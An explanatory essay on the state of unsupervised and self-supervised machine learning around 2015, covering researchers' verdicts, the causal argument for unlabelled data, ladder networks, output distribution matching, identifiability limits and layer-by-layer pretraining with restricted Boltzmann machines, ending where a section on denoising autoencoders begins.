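# Unsupervised and self-supervised machine learning around 2015, and how far it has come since

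## What unsupervised learning is, and how researchers judged it in 2015

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, people supply the correct answer for each example. Unsupervised learning uses data without such labels, such as uncaptioned photographs or untranscribed recordings. Around 2015, nearly all of the field's celebrated successes, especially in recognising images and transcribing speech, came from supervised learning. Several leading researchers nonetheless believed that machines would eventually have to learn mostly without labels, and they admitted that how to do this was still an unsolved problem.

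Unsupervised learning has changed a good deal since 2015, though much more for some kinds of data than for others. Some people took its weakness at the time as a sign that AI systems able to improve themselves were a long way off. How good a sign it was depends on exactly what was weak, so the definitions need some care.

### Five ways to learn about cats and dogs

Suppose someone has a hundred thousand photographs of cats and dogs and wants a program that tells the two apart. In supervised learning, people first label every photograph "cat" or "dog". The program is typically a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described the training in a *Nature* review. The network takes in the pixels and produces a score for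 each category. A loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct ones. The training procedure then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. This repeats over many small batches of photographs until the average loss stops falling. The network is then tested on photographs that were not used in training.

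The same three researchers gave a tutorial in December 2015 at NIPS, the field's main conference (now called NeurIPS). In the notation of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015), in *Deep Learning*, the quantity to minimise is

L(Θ) = (1/p) Σₖ C(Xₖ, Yₖ, Θ)

Here Xₖ is the k-th photograph, Yₖ is its label, Θ is the set of all the weights, p is the number of photographs, and C measures the error in the network's answer for one photograph. The formula is useful because the other kinds of learning differ mostly in how they handle the labels, Y.

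Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), notes compiled by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy while it was looking into machine learning, gives the example of a system that examines many images and finds that the ones with cats resemble each other and the ones with dogs resemble each other, though nobody asked it to sort animals. The system might also sort the images into indoor and outdoor scenes, which is an equally valid grouping but doesn't help someone who wants to find the cats. Another form of unsupervised learning is building a generative model, which captures the distribution of the data and can usually produce new examples, such as pictures of cats that never existed.

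Self-supervised learning creates labels (Y) from the input data (X). For example, the training program covers a cat's head in a photograph, and the network has to predict the missing pixels from the rest of the image. Researchers call this kind of artificial exercise a pretext task. They don't need the predicted pixels, but they hope the network has to learn something about cats to predict them.

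Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled photographs with many unlabelled ones. Open Philanthropy described a system that forms its clusters first, after which one image labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog" may be enough to name them. By late 2015 researchers had moved on to training on the labelled and unlabelled data jointly. Hinton and colleagues cited one such network, the ladder network, which misclassified about 1% of a standard set of handwritten digits with only 100 of its training examples labelled. Unlabelled data could therefore already help a lot on a small and easy problem.

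Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward. For example, a program might control a feeder with one hatch for cat food and one for dog food, and score a point whenever the visiting animal eats. It is never told directly which hatch was right. Its choices also affect what happens later, since an animal that goes hungry today may not come back tomorrow. Open Philanthropy stressed that a program's actions change the situations it has to act in later, which predictions generally do not.

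These categories are not sharply separated. McAllester (2017), in a set of lecture slides titled *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning*, pointed out that predicting the next word of a text, the colours of a grey photograph or the next frame of a video is mathematically a labelling problem, with an input, a target and a loss. The target is already in the data, so nobody has to label it by hand. McAllester concluded that there is no mathematically well-defined problem of unsupervised learning, and suggested using the term for learning from data that exist in massive quantities. On that reading, the difference is mostly in what the targets cost to obtain, and some data are hard to classify. For example, people wrote the captions under photographs on the web, but not to train a neural network.

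A reader of the 2015 verdicts on unsupervised learning could conclude that learning without labels did not work, even though networks trained without labels were already successful at predicting the next word. LeCun and colleagues praised these networks and explained how one comes to represent Tuesday much like Wednesday, and Sweden much like Norway, though no expert had specified the features that make them alike. But they wrote this in a passage about language, and when they discussed unsupervised learning by name, they mainly cited work on networks that reconstruct or generate their input. Open Philanthropy likewise mentioned next-word prediction as a success of recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) in a passage that credited the field's progress to supervised learning.

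### Representations, and how to tell a good one

Much of the interest in unlabelled data concerns the representations that form inside a network. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, which is called a representation when it is used for later tasks. LeCun and colleagues explained that in a network that recognises objects, the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects small arrangements of edges, and the third detects parts of familiar objects.

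They used dogs to show why this matters. Two photographs of Samoyeds, a white, wolf-like breed, can differ in almost every pixel if the poses and backgrounds differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on the same background can look nearly identical. A simple classifier that works directly on the pixels will therefore group the Samoyed with the wolf. A good representation moves the two Samoyeds closer together and the wolf further away, so the simple classifier may then work well.

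That suggests a way of measuring how good a representation is. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. Feed in a photograph x, and read off the representation r(x), a list of numbers r₁ to rₙ. Then train a linear classifier on top, which computes

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

and answers "dog" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The training adjusts only the w's and the threshold. This is a linear probe. Because the classifier is so simple, a high score means that the frozen network had already done most of the work of separating cats from dogs.

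A representation can also serve as a starting point for further training. In pretraining, a network is first trained on plentiful data. In fine-tuning, the same network is then trained on the task of interest, with its weights still free to change. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, argued that when labels are few compared with the size of the network, it makes sense to learn the feature detectors from some other source and use the labels to adjust them. That source can also be a different supervised task with abundant labels, which for images was a serious rival to pretraining without labels. Bengio and colleagues conceded that pretraining without labels may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the final task, but thought this acceptable where computation is cheap and labels are expensive.

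Fine-tuning and the linear probe measure different things. A network can do badly under a probe and still be an excellent starting point for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change the network's features, while the probe uses them as they are. The choice of test can therefore affect how unsupervised methods compare with supervised ones.

### The supervised record that everything else had to match

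Researchers measured progress on images with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had gathered and labelled. The version for the annual competition had about a million images in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. Entrants trained models on the labelled images, and the models then had to classify new ones.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a detector for cat fur works in the corner as well as in the middle. The design was over twenty years old. According to LeCun and colleagues, AlexNet almost halved the error rate of the best competing approaches. They attributed its success to efficient use of graphics processors, a method called dropout that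 keeps a network from memorising its training set, extra training images made by deforming the originals, and the rectified linear unit. This unit is the function f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. It made deep networks trainable from labels alone. Until then, one of the main practical uses of unsupervised pretraining had been to get deep networks to train at all.

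After that, researchers mostly added more layers. LeCun (2019), in slides on the history of the hardware, gave AlexNet and an immediate successor 8 to 20 layers, and used the label "depth inflation" for the progression from there through VGG and GoogLeNet to the residual networks of December 2015. A residual network has shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers past them and add it to their output, so that the training signal is not lost in a very deep network. The most common version has 50 layers. In May 2015 LeCun and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks approached human performance on some tasks. By November 2016, in a talk abstract printed in Robohub's *Yann LeCun* (2016), LeCun was claiming that image recognition rivalled human accuracy, and he immediately added that all of these systems depended on inputs labelled by humans.

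Speech recognition followed the same pattern, but had more room for improvement. Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu, told Open Philanthropy that the best systems got about 6 to 7% of words wrong in clean recordings and about 30% in noisy ones. The first improvement he discussed was getting more labelled data. He then mentioned using data that were "not entirely supervised" as one of many other options, which included adding artificial noise to quiet recordings.

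### What researchers said at the time

The *Nature* review comes closest to an official verdict, since its three authors had led the revival of neural networks. LeCun and colleagues wrote that unsupervised learning had helped set off that revival. From around 2006, researchers used it to prepare deep networks before training them on labelled data. The successes of purely supervised learning then overshadowed it, and the preparatory stage turned out to be needed only for small data sets. LeCun and colleagues still expected unsupervised learning "to become far more important in the longer term".

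The two halves of that verdict rest on different kinds of evidence. The admission that unsupervised pretraining had become dispensable is credible partly because it was awkward for the researchers making it, who had championed the method. Their expectation relies on an analogy. They argued that humans and animals discover the structure of the world by observing it, without being told the name of every object. That is a reason to think such learning is possible, but it is little evidence that the methods of 2015 were close to achieving it, and they did not say when they expected it to happen.

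Seven months later, Hinton and colleagues ended the tutorial with a list of challenges and open problems. Unsupervised learning comes first, ahead of long-term dependencies, language understanding, training methods, hardware, the link to biology and reinforcement learning. It is the only item with a sub-heading, "How to evaluate?". Elsewhere in the tutorial, they discussed Boltzmann machines, a type of network that Hinton had introduced in the 1980s, which combined supervised and unsupervised learning in a single simple rule. They wrote that these networks had all the right properties but "don't really work", or at least do not scale.

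Open Philanthropy's notes from conversations in March and April 2015 record the views of two more junior researchers. Chris Olah had been in machine learning for at most two and a half years, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. The notes summarize their main points and are not a transcript, so the exact wording is weak evidence. Steinhardt said that researchers had a very limited understanding of almost every area of the field except supervised learning. That made the other areas risky to work in, and a student expected to have about fifteen first-author papers before applying for a top academic job had good reason to avoid them.

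The notes also include, under Olah's name, a third-hand account of a complaint by Yoshua Bengio. Companies were hiring a large share of the people in deep learning, and Bengio thought the focus on supervised learning and the relative neglect of unsupervised learning were an example of short-term goals crowding out long-term ones. According to the notes, there was several orders of magnitude more unlabelled data than labelled data.

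Open Philanthropy listed areas where progress within about five years looked likely or was at least hoped for, including translation, voice recognition, dialogue systems and text summarization. It put unsupervised and semi-supervised learning on a separate list of things that may become increasingly important "further down the line", once researchers have made the easier gains in supervised learning.

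Unsupervised learning may have been weak in 2015 partly because few people were working on it, and not only because it was hard. According to the notes, less research was happening outside supervised learning than before, and many people were recasting their problems as supervised ones. If that explanation is right, the poor results partly reflected a lack of effort, which can return quickly. But neglect cannot explain everything, because researchers left for methods that worked better. Boltzmann machines had been around for some thirty years and had very able advocates, and the pretraining methods had been at the centre of attention only a few years earlier.

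### LeCun's cake

At NIPS in December 2016, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, said that if intelligence is a cake, most of the cake is unsupervised learning, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The comparison, which people still remember, described what he thought intelligence would need rather than the AI that existed. In slides from the following month, *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) equated the AI of the day with supervised learning and called unsupervised learning "the missing link".

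The cake analogy rests on an estimate of how much information each training sample provides. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, which is one bit for "cat" or "dog" and about ten for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. LeCun put supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, reinforcement learning at a few bits for some samples only, and the prediction of raw data such as video frames at millions of bits per sample. By this count, the labels on a million ImageNet photographs total roughly ten million bits, which a handful of video clips would match. The weakness of the argument is that some bits are more useful than others, and most of those in a video of a dog describe fur and grass. LeCun himself warned on his slide that the millions of bits are unreliable. In the abstract of his 2016 NeurIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, he wrote that the main technical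 difficulty is that the world is only partially predictable.

Reinforcement-learning researchers disliked LeCun's comparison of their field to the cherry on a cake. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts that DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the same picture in 2017 along with a technique that learns even from failed attempts by treating whatever happened as if it had been the goal. The reply was fair, since LeCun's estimate that reinforcement learning provides only a few bits of feedback assumes that rewards are rare. In February 2019 LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" in the analogy. He conceded that the approach did not work very well for video.

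### What "primitive" could mean

Someone who called unsupervised learning primitive in 2015 might have meant that it gave weak results, that nobody agreed on how to measure it, or that nobody had a theory of it. All three were true to some extent, but they have different implications.

Unsupervised learning's results in 2015 were weak where labels were plentiful. Unsupervised pretraining had stopped adding much in those cases, and Carl Doersch and colleagues measured the shortfall that year in an experiment where a network learned to place patches of an image. LeCun and colleagues reported that pretraining clearly helped when labels were scarce, and the ladder network had performed well with only 100 labelled digits. But researchers made their reputations on benchmarks with a million labels, where unsupervised learning added little.

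Researchers also lacked an agreed way to measure unsupervised learning. Supervised image classifiers can usually be compared by their error rates on new photographs. McAllester used the example of colouring grey photographs to show why nothing so simple works without labels. A dog's collar that is grey in the picture may have been red or blue, so any particular guess will probably be wrong even if the network has a perfect model of collars. Scoring the best of several guesses doesn't solve the problem, because in a complex picture none of them will match. Researchers could instead judge the representation by how well it worked on a later task, with a probe or with fine-tuning, but this requires labels. Without a common score, it is hard to tell whether a field is progressing, and results may look poor or good partly because of the test.

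Steinhardt's remark and McAllester's conclusion both suggest that unsupervised learning lacked a theory, but Hinton and colleagues ended their tutorial by calling for a more scientific approach to deep learning as a whole. Open Philanthropy recorded, in a passage about supervised speech recognition, that adjusting a network's architecture was more of an art than a science. Supervised learning had advanced from AlexNet to the residual networks without much theory, so the lack of theory is the poorest guide to how long unsupervised learning would stay weak.

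## Why unlabelled data should help at all

In 2015 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and then at Google, could explain in a few sentences why supervised learning works. With enough labelled data, a network makes about as many errors on new examples as on its training examples, so lowering the training error also lowers the error on new examples. He had no such explanation for unsupervised learning. In an interview with Beyer (2015), published as *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said he couldn't even articulate what he wanted from it, though he was convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses".

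Someone who sorts photographs of cats and dogs wants to know p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the photograph x. The difficulty is that unlabelled photographs only provide information about p(x), which describes how common different kinds of photograph are. In general, neither determines the other.

An ordinary classifier cannot learn from unlabelled photographs. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs gives each a probability, and the two add up to 1 whatever its weights are. Without a label, we know only that a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The network already gives that a probability of 1, so no change to the weights can improve on it. Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, called it well known that unlabelled data cannot help a model that estimates p(y|x) directly. Unlabelled data can help only if something connects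 p(x) to p(y|x), and that connection has to come from an assumption about the world.

### Two humps and a birthday

Suppose each photograph is reduced to a single score x, and there are equally many cats and dogs. Cats' scores are normally distributed around −2 and dogs' around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A plot of many unlabelled scores has two humps with a dip at 0, where the curve is only about a quarter as high as at its peaks. Even without labels, it is clear that the boundary belongs at 0. Once someone has named the two groups, this boundary misclassifies about 2.3% of the animals.

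Now suppose there are no unlabelled photographs, only one labelled cat and one labelled dog. The natural choice is to put the boundary halfway between them. But neither animal is likely to be exactly typical, so the boundary will usually be off to one side, with a variance of 1/2 around the correct position. The average error is

Φ(−2/√1.5) ≈ 5%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (Roughly once in 400 attempts, the labelled cat will outscore the labelled dog and the names will come out swapped, but this affects both methods.) The unlabelled photographs therefore cut the error by more than half. With ten labelled animals of each kind, however, the halfway method already gets down to about 2.5%, and unlabelled photographs have almost nothing left to add. Researchers had seen the same pattern with unsupervised pretraining.

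In other cases, unlabelled data don't help at all. Suppose x is a child's birthday and y is whether the child starts school this year or next, which depends on a cut-off date. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, a register of a million birthdays looks the same whether the cut-off is in September or in January. Only children whose school year is known can help narrow down the cut-off date. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, makes the same point with an abstract, uniformly distributed x.

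### The causal argument

In their 2015 tutorial, Hinton and colleagues argued that the direction of cause and effect decides which of these situations applies. Their first premise is that the label is among the causes of the input. For example, a dog in front of the camera causes a certain pattern of pixels. The collection of photographs is then a mixture:

p(x) = p(x|cat) p(cat) + p(x|dog) p(dog)

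The second premise is that the best possible model of the photographs must involve the species, explicitly or implicitly, because the species is part of how the photographs came about. Researchers who train a network to find the hidden factors behind the variation in photographs are therefore likely to find the species among them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the label:

p(dog|x) = p(x|dog) p(dog) / p(x)

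In the example with two humps, this works out to 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), which rises from about 2% at a score of −1 to about 98% at a score of 1. The formula depends only on the position and shape of the humps, which unlabelled data reveal. One labelled example per class is then enough to tell which hump belongs to which class.

The second premise is the weak one, because the mixture formula holds for any two variables, whichever causes the other. For example, the year's birthdays are a mixture of those before the cut-off and those after it, but their distribution is flat, so someone modelling it has no reason to split it at that date. The causal premise therefore has to add something that the formula doesn't provide.

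The tutorial cited *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which supplied the missing part. The paper assumed that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. For instance, we can't infer when children are born from school rules, or the rules from the birth register. Unlabelled examples of x therefore don't help us predict y if x causes y. If y causes x, then p(x) and p(y|x) both depend on the mechanism and the frequency of the causes, so each will usually contain some information about the other. In the paper's handwriting example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which produces the image.

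Schölkopf and colleagues' evidence was a re-analysis of results from three earlier studies. They said that they had proved no theorems and run no new experiments. Two later reviews, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), report that the re-analysis supported the prediction, and the second mentions similar findings for language. But the prediction is only that unlabelled data may help when y causes x, and the benefit can be tiny. If cats scored −0.5 on average and dogs 0.5, the two humps would merge into one, and it would take a very large number of photographs to detect the two groups.

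Many real problems don't fit neatly into either case. A doctor predicting a disease may have both risk factors, which help cause it, and test results, which it causes. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) extends the argument to such mixed inputs, where the useful information is in how test results vary among patients with the same risk factors. ImageNet doesn't fit perfectly either, because people labelled the photographs after looking at them, so strictly speaking the photograph caused the label. The argument still works as long as they usually identified the animal correctly.

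### Too many causes, and the case against reconstruction

A photograph of a dog has many causes besides the dog, including the lamp, the sofa, the camera and the time of day. In *Distributed Representations*, a chapter from a January 2015 draft of the textbook, Bengio and his co-authors proposed that a network should separate all these causes from each other, since nobody knows in advance which one will matter. In the later version of the book, they called this the "brute force solution" and said it was not feasible, because no representation can capture all or even most of the factors behind an image. The training objective determines which causes a network with limited capacity keeps.

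The most common objective was reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Its error is usually measured as the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. *Representation Learning* describes a failure in which an autoencoder trained for a robot left a ping-pong ball out of its reconstructions, although the robot's task depended on the ball. The same robot could handle baseballs, which cover more pixels. If a ball covers 50 pixels in an image of 10,000, leaving it out affects only half a percent of the image, so a network whose code has too little room for both the ball and the texture of the table will omit the ball.

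Rasmus and colleagues objected more generally that features which stay the same whatever the dog's pose can't be used to rebuild a particular photograph, because they leave out the pose. Most of the information needed to restore every pixel is irrelevant to recognising the dog, and it takes up space that useful features could occupy.

### The ladder network

They designed the ladder network to avoid this conflict. It processes each image twice, once clean and once with random noise added to the input and to every layer. A decoder then works back down from the top layer and tries to recover the clean version of each layer from the noisy one. Direct connections carry each noisy layer across to the decoder, so the lower layers can supply details such as the exact position of a pen stroke, and the upper layers don't need to store them. Training minimises

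C = C_labels + Σ λₗ ‖zₗ − ẑₗ‖²

Here C_labels is the error on the labelled examples, zₗ is the clean version of layer l, ẑₗ is the decoder's estimate of it, and λₗ sets how much that layer counts. The second term needs no labels. Training minimises both terms together, so the labels influence which features the network learns from the unlabelled images.

Rasmus and colleagues tested it on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, without letting the network use the arrangement of the pixels. They compared it with the same kind of network trained on the labels alone:

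| Labelled digits | Error, labels only | Error, ladder network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.74% | 1.06% |
| 1,000 | 5.70% | 0.84% |
| All 60,000 | 0.80% | 0.57% |

With 100 labels, adding unlabelled digits removed about 95% of the errors, which was the best evidence of 2015 that unlabelled data can help. The result also beat the best earlier method in the comparison, which had an error of 2.12%. It complicates the case against reconstruction, because a version that had to recover only the clean pixels, and not the layers above, did almost as well, with an error of 1.09%. Reconstruction may therefore be less harmful when the upper layers don't have to carry all the detail.

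There were nonetheless good reasons to interpret this success cautiously. Rasmus and colleagues had used another 10,000 labelled digits to choose the network's settings. This was customary, but they acknowledged that nobody with only 100 labels could do it. They also said MNIST was so easy that 100 labels there correspond to far more in many other data sets. The digits form fairly distinct groups, much like the two humps, so the labels are needed mainly to name the groups.

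On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the gain was much smaller. With 4,000 labels, a simplified ladder network reduced the error from 23.33% to 20.40%, while training on all 50,000 labels reduced it to 9.27%. Using the remaining photographs without labels therefore cut the error by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 14 when they were labelled. Rasmus and colleagues hadn't tried the full ladder network on CIFAR-10, so it might have done better. Oliver, Odena and colleagues later argued, in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, that the standard tests for such methods ignore many problems that arise in real applications.

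### Sutskever's doubt

At the ICLR conference in spring 2015, Sutskever suggested to Roland Memisevic, then at the University of Montreal, that unsupervised learning, at least as people had been pursuing it, might be completely misguided. He also questioned the practice of training networks to reconstruct their inputs. Memisevic thought this outrageous and argued against it, but later admitted that Sutskever might be right. Memisevic recalled the conversation in an interview with RE-WORK, a company that organises AI conferences.

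This is one man's recollection of a chat, but it fits what Sutskever told Beyer that August. Sutskever said that unsupervised learning had not yet made a profound difference in any important application. His test for success, which nobody had yet passed, was for a system to passively watch a lot of YouTube videos and then learn to recognise objects more accurately than it could have without them.

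Memisevic drew a different conclusion from the same doubt. He argued that children get many labels besides the names of things, in answer to the common claim that they must learn without supervision because they hear "this is a dog" only a handful of times. They see that an object breaks when it falls, that one object can hide another, and that the view changes when they move their heads. Being told that a picture shows "a cat and a dog" can even teach the word "and". He suspected that the mystery of unsupervised learning might disappear, and that researchers would end up with something closer to transfer learning, in which a network trained on some tasks applies what it learned to others.

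This is close to what researchers now call self-supervised learning, and it lets them choose from many more targets than the pixels of the input. It doesn't explain why learning that a cup breaks should help a network recognise a dog. Learning one task helps with the other only if the two share underlying causes, which is again an assumption about the world.

### Matching the answers instead of the inputs

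Reconstruction ignores the labels altogether, so there is no reason why a network that gets better at it should get better at the task. In November, Sutskever offered his own alternative with Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015). *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* proposed using unlabelled inputs together with a separate collection of answers that nobody has matched to those inputs. For speech recognition, these might be recordings and unrelated text. If a recogniser produces gibberish, it must be making mistakes, even if nobody knows what the speakers said.

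In symbols, they looked for a function F from inputs to answers such that

Distr[F(x)] = Distr[y]

which means that the recogniser's outputs, taken together, should have the same statistics as real text. A perfect recogniser meets this condition automatically, so the objective can't conflict with the task in the way that reconstruction can. The reverse isn't true, since a function can satisfy the condition and still be wrong. If half of all animals are dogs, the condition only requires a classifier to say "dog" half the time, and tossing a coin does that too. The method therefore needs answers with a rich structure, such as sentences.

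Their most informative experiment used the text of Darwin's *The Origin of Species*. They replaced each letter with a digit according to a fixed scheme, and then each digit with a handwritten image of it. A classifier had to name the digits in the images, while a second network tried to distinguish 20 of its consecutive answers from 20 consecutive digits of the coded text. This training alone did not produce an accurate classifier, but adding four labelled images reduced the error to 4.7%. At least six of the ten digits had no labelled example, so the classifier must have identified them from the statistics of the text.

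The success was fragile. With two labelled digits instead of four, the error was 72%, and training was highly sensitive to its settings. The images and text had also been constructed to match. In another experiment, Sutskever and colleagues used a related method to crack simple ciphers, in which both texts had the same statistics, but it failed to match English words with Spanish ones when the texts came from different books. They nonetheless claim in their abstract that an improvement on the supervised task is almost guaranteed when the space of possible answers is large enough. That depends on being able to optimise the objective, and they conceded that they had no reliable method for training more complex models with it.

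Later researchers made the idea work on real speech, but with the same weakness. *Unsupervised Learning of Predictors from Unpaired Input-Output Samples* (2016) criticised the original objective for not exploiting the structure of the answers and used a language model to supply it. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition via Segmental Empirical Output Distribution Matching* (2018) describes a system that learned to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, without labelled pairs. When the experimenters gave the system the start and end of each phoneme and took its language statistics from transcripts of the same recordings, it came close to supervised training. When the statistics came from other transcripts, its error rate was 40.1%, against 31.1% for the supervised system.

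### What theory can and cannot promise

The hope of separating all the causes of an image from unlabelled data ran into a mathematical obstacle, and Francesco Locatello and colleagues later proved a general impossibility result about it. A small example shows the problem. Suppose the photographs vary only in the size of the animal, h₁, and the darkness of its coat, h₂, and that these are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

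u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Any model that generates photographs from size and darkness can be rewritten to generate the same photographs, with the same probabilities, from u and v. No number of unlabelled photographs can show which pair is the real one.

This mix-up is harmless for most purposes, because a linear probe can recover the size as (u + v)/√2. A worse one treats h₁ and h₂ as coordinates on a map and rotates each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The distribution stays the same, but a linear probe can no longer recover the size. A model can therefore describe the photographs perfectly and still have a representation that is awkward to use, which undermines the hope expressed in the tutorial that a good enough model of x makes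 y easy to find. The impossibility result holds only if we assume nothing more about the factors or how they produce the image. In practice, researchers restrict both through their choice of network and training task, so the result doesn't show that unsupervised learning is useless.

In 2023 Sutskever proposed an explanation of unsupervised learning in terms of compression, drawing on an old link between the two. An ideal code uses −log₂ p(x) bits to store x, so a better model of the data is also a better compressor. If photographs and labels share some structure, they take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. In the example with two humps, a label takes 1 bit to store on its own, but only about 0.09 bits on average for someone who knows the score and the shape of the humps.

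Compression gives unsupervised learning a measurable goal, which Sutskever had said it lacked in 2015. It also shows how much there is to gain when the inputs and labels are related, but it doesn't guarantee that they are related in a way unlabelled data can reveal. Even the best possible compression of a birth register contains no information about the school's cut-off date. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that produces the data, but no algorithm can do this in general.

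More recent theory has returned to matching distributions. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) applies the idea to a network's internal representations, whereas Sutskever and colleagues applied it to the network's outputs.

With a strong enough assumption, it is possible to prove that a pretext task helps. Suppose a network sees the head of an animal, x₁, and has to predict the tail, x₂. Assume that once the species is known, the head provides no further information about the tail. The best prediction, in terms of squared error, is then

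E[x₂|x₁] = p(cat|x₁) × (average cat tail) + p(dog|x₁) × (average dog tail)

The prediction depends on the head only through the probability that the head belongs to a dog. As long as the average cat and dog tails differ, a network that predicts tails perfectly has also learned to tell cats from dogs, and a linear probe can recover the species. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* points out that the co-training theorem, an older result about learning from unlabelled data, relies on the same kind of independence, and that we would normally expect it when the label is the only cause of both parts. Real animals don't satisfy it exactly. A black head usually comes with a black tail, whatever the species, so the network will also learn about coat colour, and the probe will need some labels to separate species from colour.

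## Layer-by-layer pretraining, 2006 to 2012

Researchers used unlabelled data well before they could prove that it helps. From 2006 to about 2012, they mostly used it for layer-by-layer pretraining, the method that had set off the revival of neural networks. They trained a deep network one layer at a time without labels, then trained the whole network with labels.

### Why deep networks were hard to train

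Nobody appears to have successfully trained deep multi-layer networks before 2006, according to *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010). LeCun's convolutional networks of the 1990s, which had several layers, were a partial exception. When researchers started from random weights and trained on labelled examples, adding layers often made the results worse.

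Deep networks were hard to train partly because the training signal shrinks as it passes down through the layers. Units in these networks typically passed their sums through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1/4. To calculate how a weight at the bottom affects the loss, the training procedure multiplies the slopes of all the layers above it, along with their weights. Across five layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4⁵ = 1,024, so the bottom layer hardly changes unless large weights make up for it. Hinton and colleagues described a similar problem in recurrent networks, where the signal can shrink or explode as it passes back through many time steps.

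Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, pointed to another difficulty. The lower layers should produce features that suit the fully trained upper layers, but the upper layers are trained on those same features. The top two layers can also memorise the training examples even if the layers below produce poor features, so a low training error doesn't show that the lower layers have learned anything useful.

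### One layer at a time

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and groups led by Bengio and LeCun soon followed with variants. To train a network with three hidden layers to read handwritten digits, for example, researchers first train the bottom layer alone to model the pixels, without telling it which digit each image shows. They then freeze that layer and run all the images through it, which turns each one into a list of numbers. The second layer trains on these lists as if they were images, and the third trains on the output of the second. Finally, the researchers add an output layer with one unit for each of the ten digits and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples.

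Each layer therefore has its own task, and the training signal only has to pass through one layer at a time. When training with labels begins, every layer already responds to some regularity in the images. The procedure works with any method that can train a single layer without labels, and two such methods became standard.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Hinton's group used the restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified version of the Boltzmann machines that had failed to scale. It has a visible unit xⱼ for each pixel and a number of hidden units hᵢ, and each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Every hidden unit has a connection to every pixel. The restriction is that there are no connections between one pixel and another, or between one hidden unit and another. Each combination of pixels and hidden units has an energy

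E(x, h) = −Σᵢⱼ hᵢWᵢⱼxⱼ − Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢhᵢ

and a probability proportional to e^(−E), so combinations with low energy are likely. W contains the weights of the connections, and the biases b and c determine how readily each unit comes on by itself. Because of the restriction, the hidden units are independent of each other for any given image, and

P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = sigmoid(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ)

For example, a hidden unit with a bias of −3 and a weight of 2 to each of two neighbouring pixels turns on with a probability of about 5% if both pixels are off, 27% if one is on and 73% if both are. The unit is therefore a crude detector of pen strokes that pass through both pixels. A matching formula gives the probability that each pixel is on, given the hidden units, so the machine can also generate images.

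Training should make real digits more probable than other images. The exact rule compares how often pixel j and hidden unit i are on together when the machine receives real digits and when it generates its own images. If they are on together more often with real digits, the rule raises the weight between them. The frequency for generated images is hard to compute because it is an average over all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

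Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts from a real digit and stays close to it. The procedure switches the hidden units on or off at random according to their probabilities, redraws the pixels from the hidden units, and then calculates the hidden units again from the redrawn pixels. It then changes each weight by

ΔWᵢⱼ = ε(⟨hᵢxⱼ⟩_real − ⟨hᵢxⱼ⟩_redrawn)

where the angle brackets stand for averages over a batch of digits and ε is a small step size. If the redrawn digits have the same statistics as the real ones, the weights stop changing. This is only an approximation, but Erhan and colleagues noted that it very often has the same sign as the true gradient, which means that it usually moves a weight in the right direction.

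A stack of restricted Boltzmann machines forms a deep belief network. It is a generative model, but researchers who wanted a classifier copied its weights into an ordinary neural network, which they then fine-tuned.

### The denoising autoencoder

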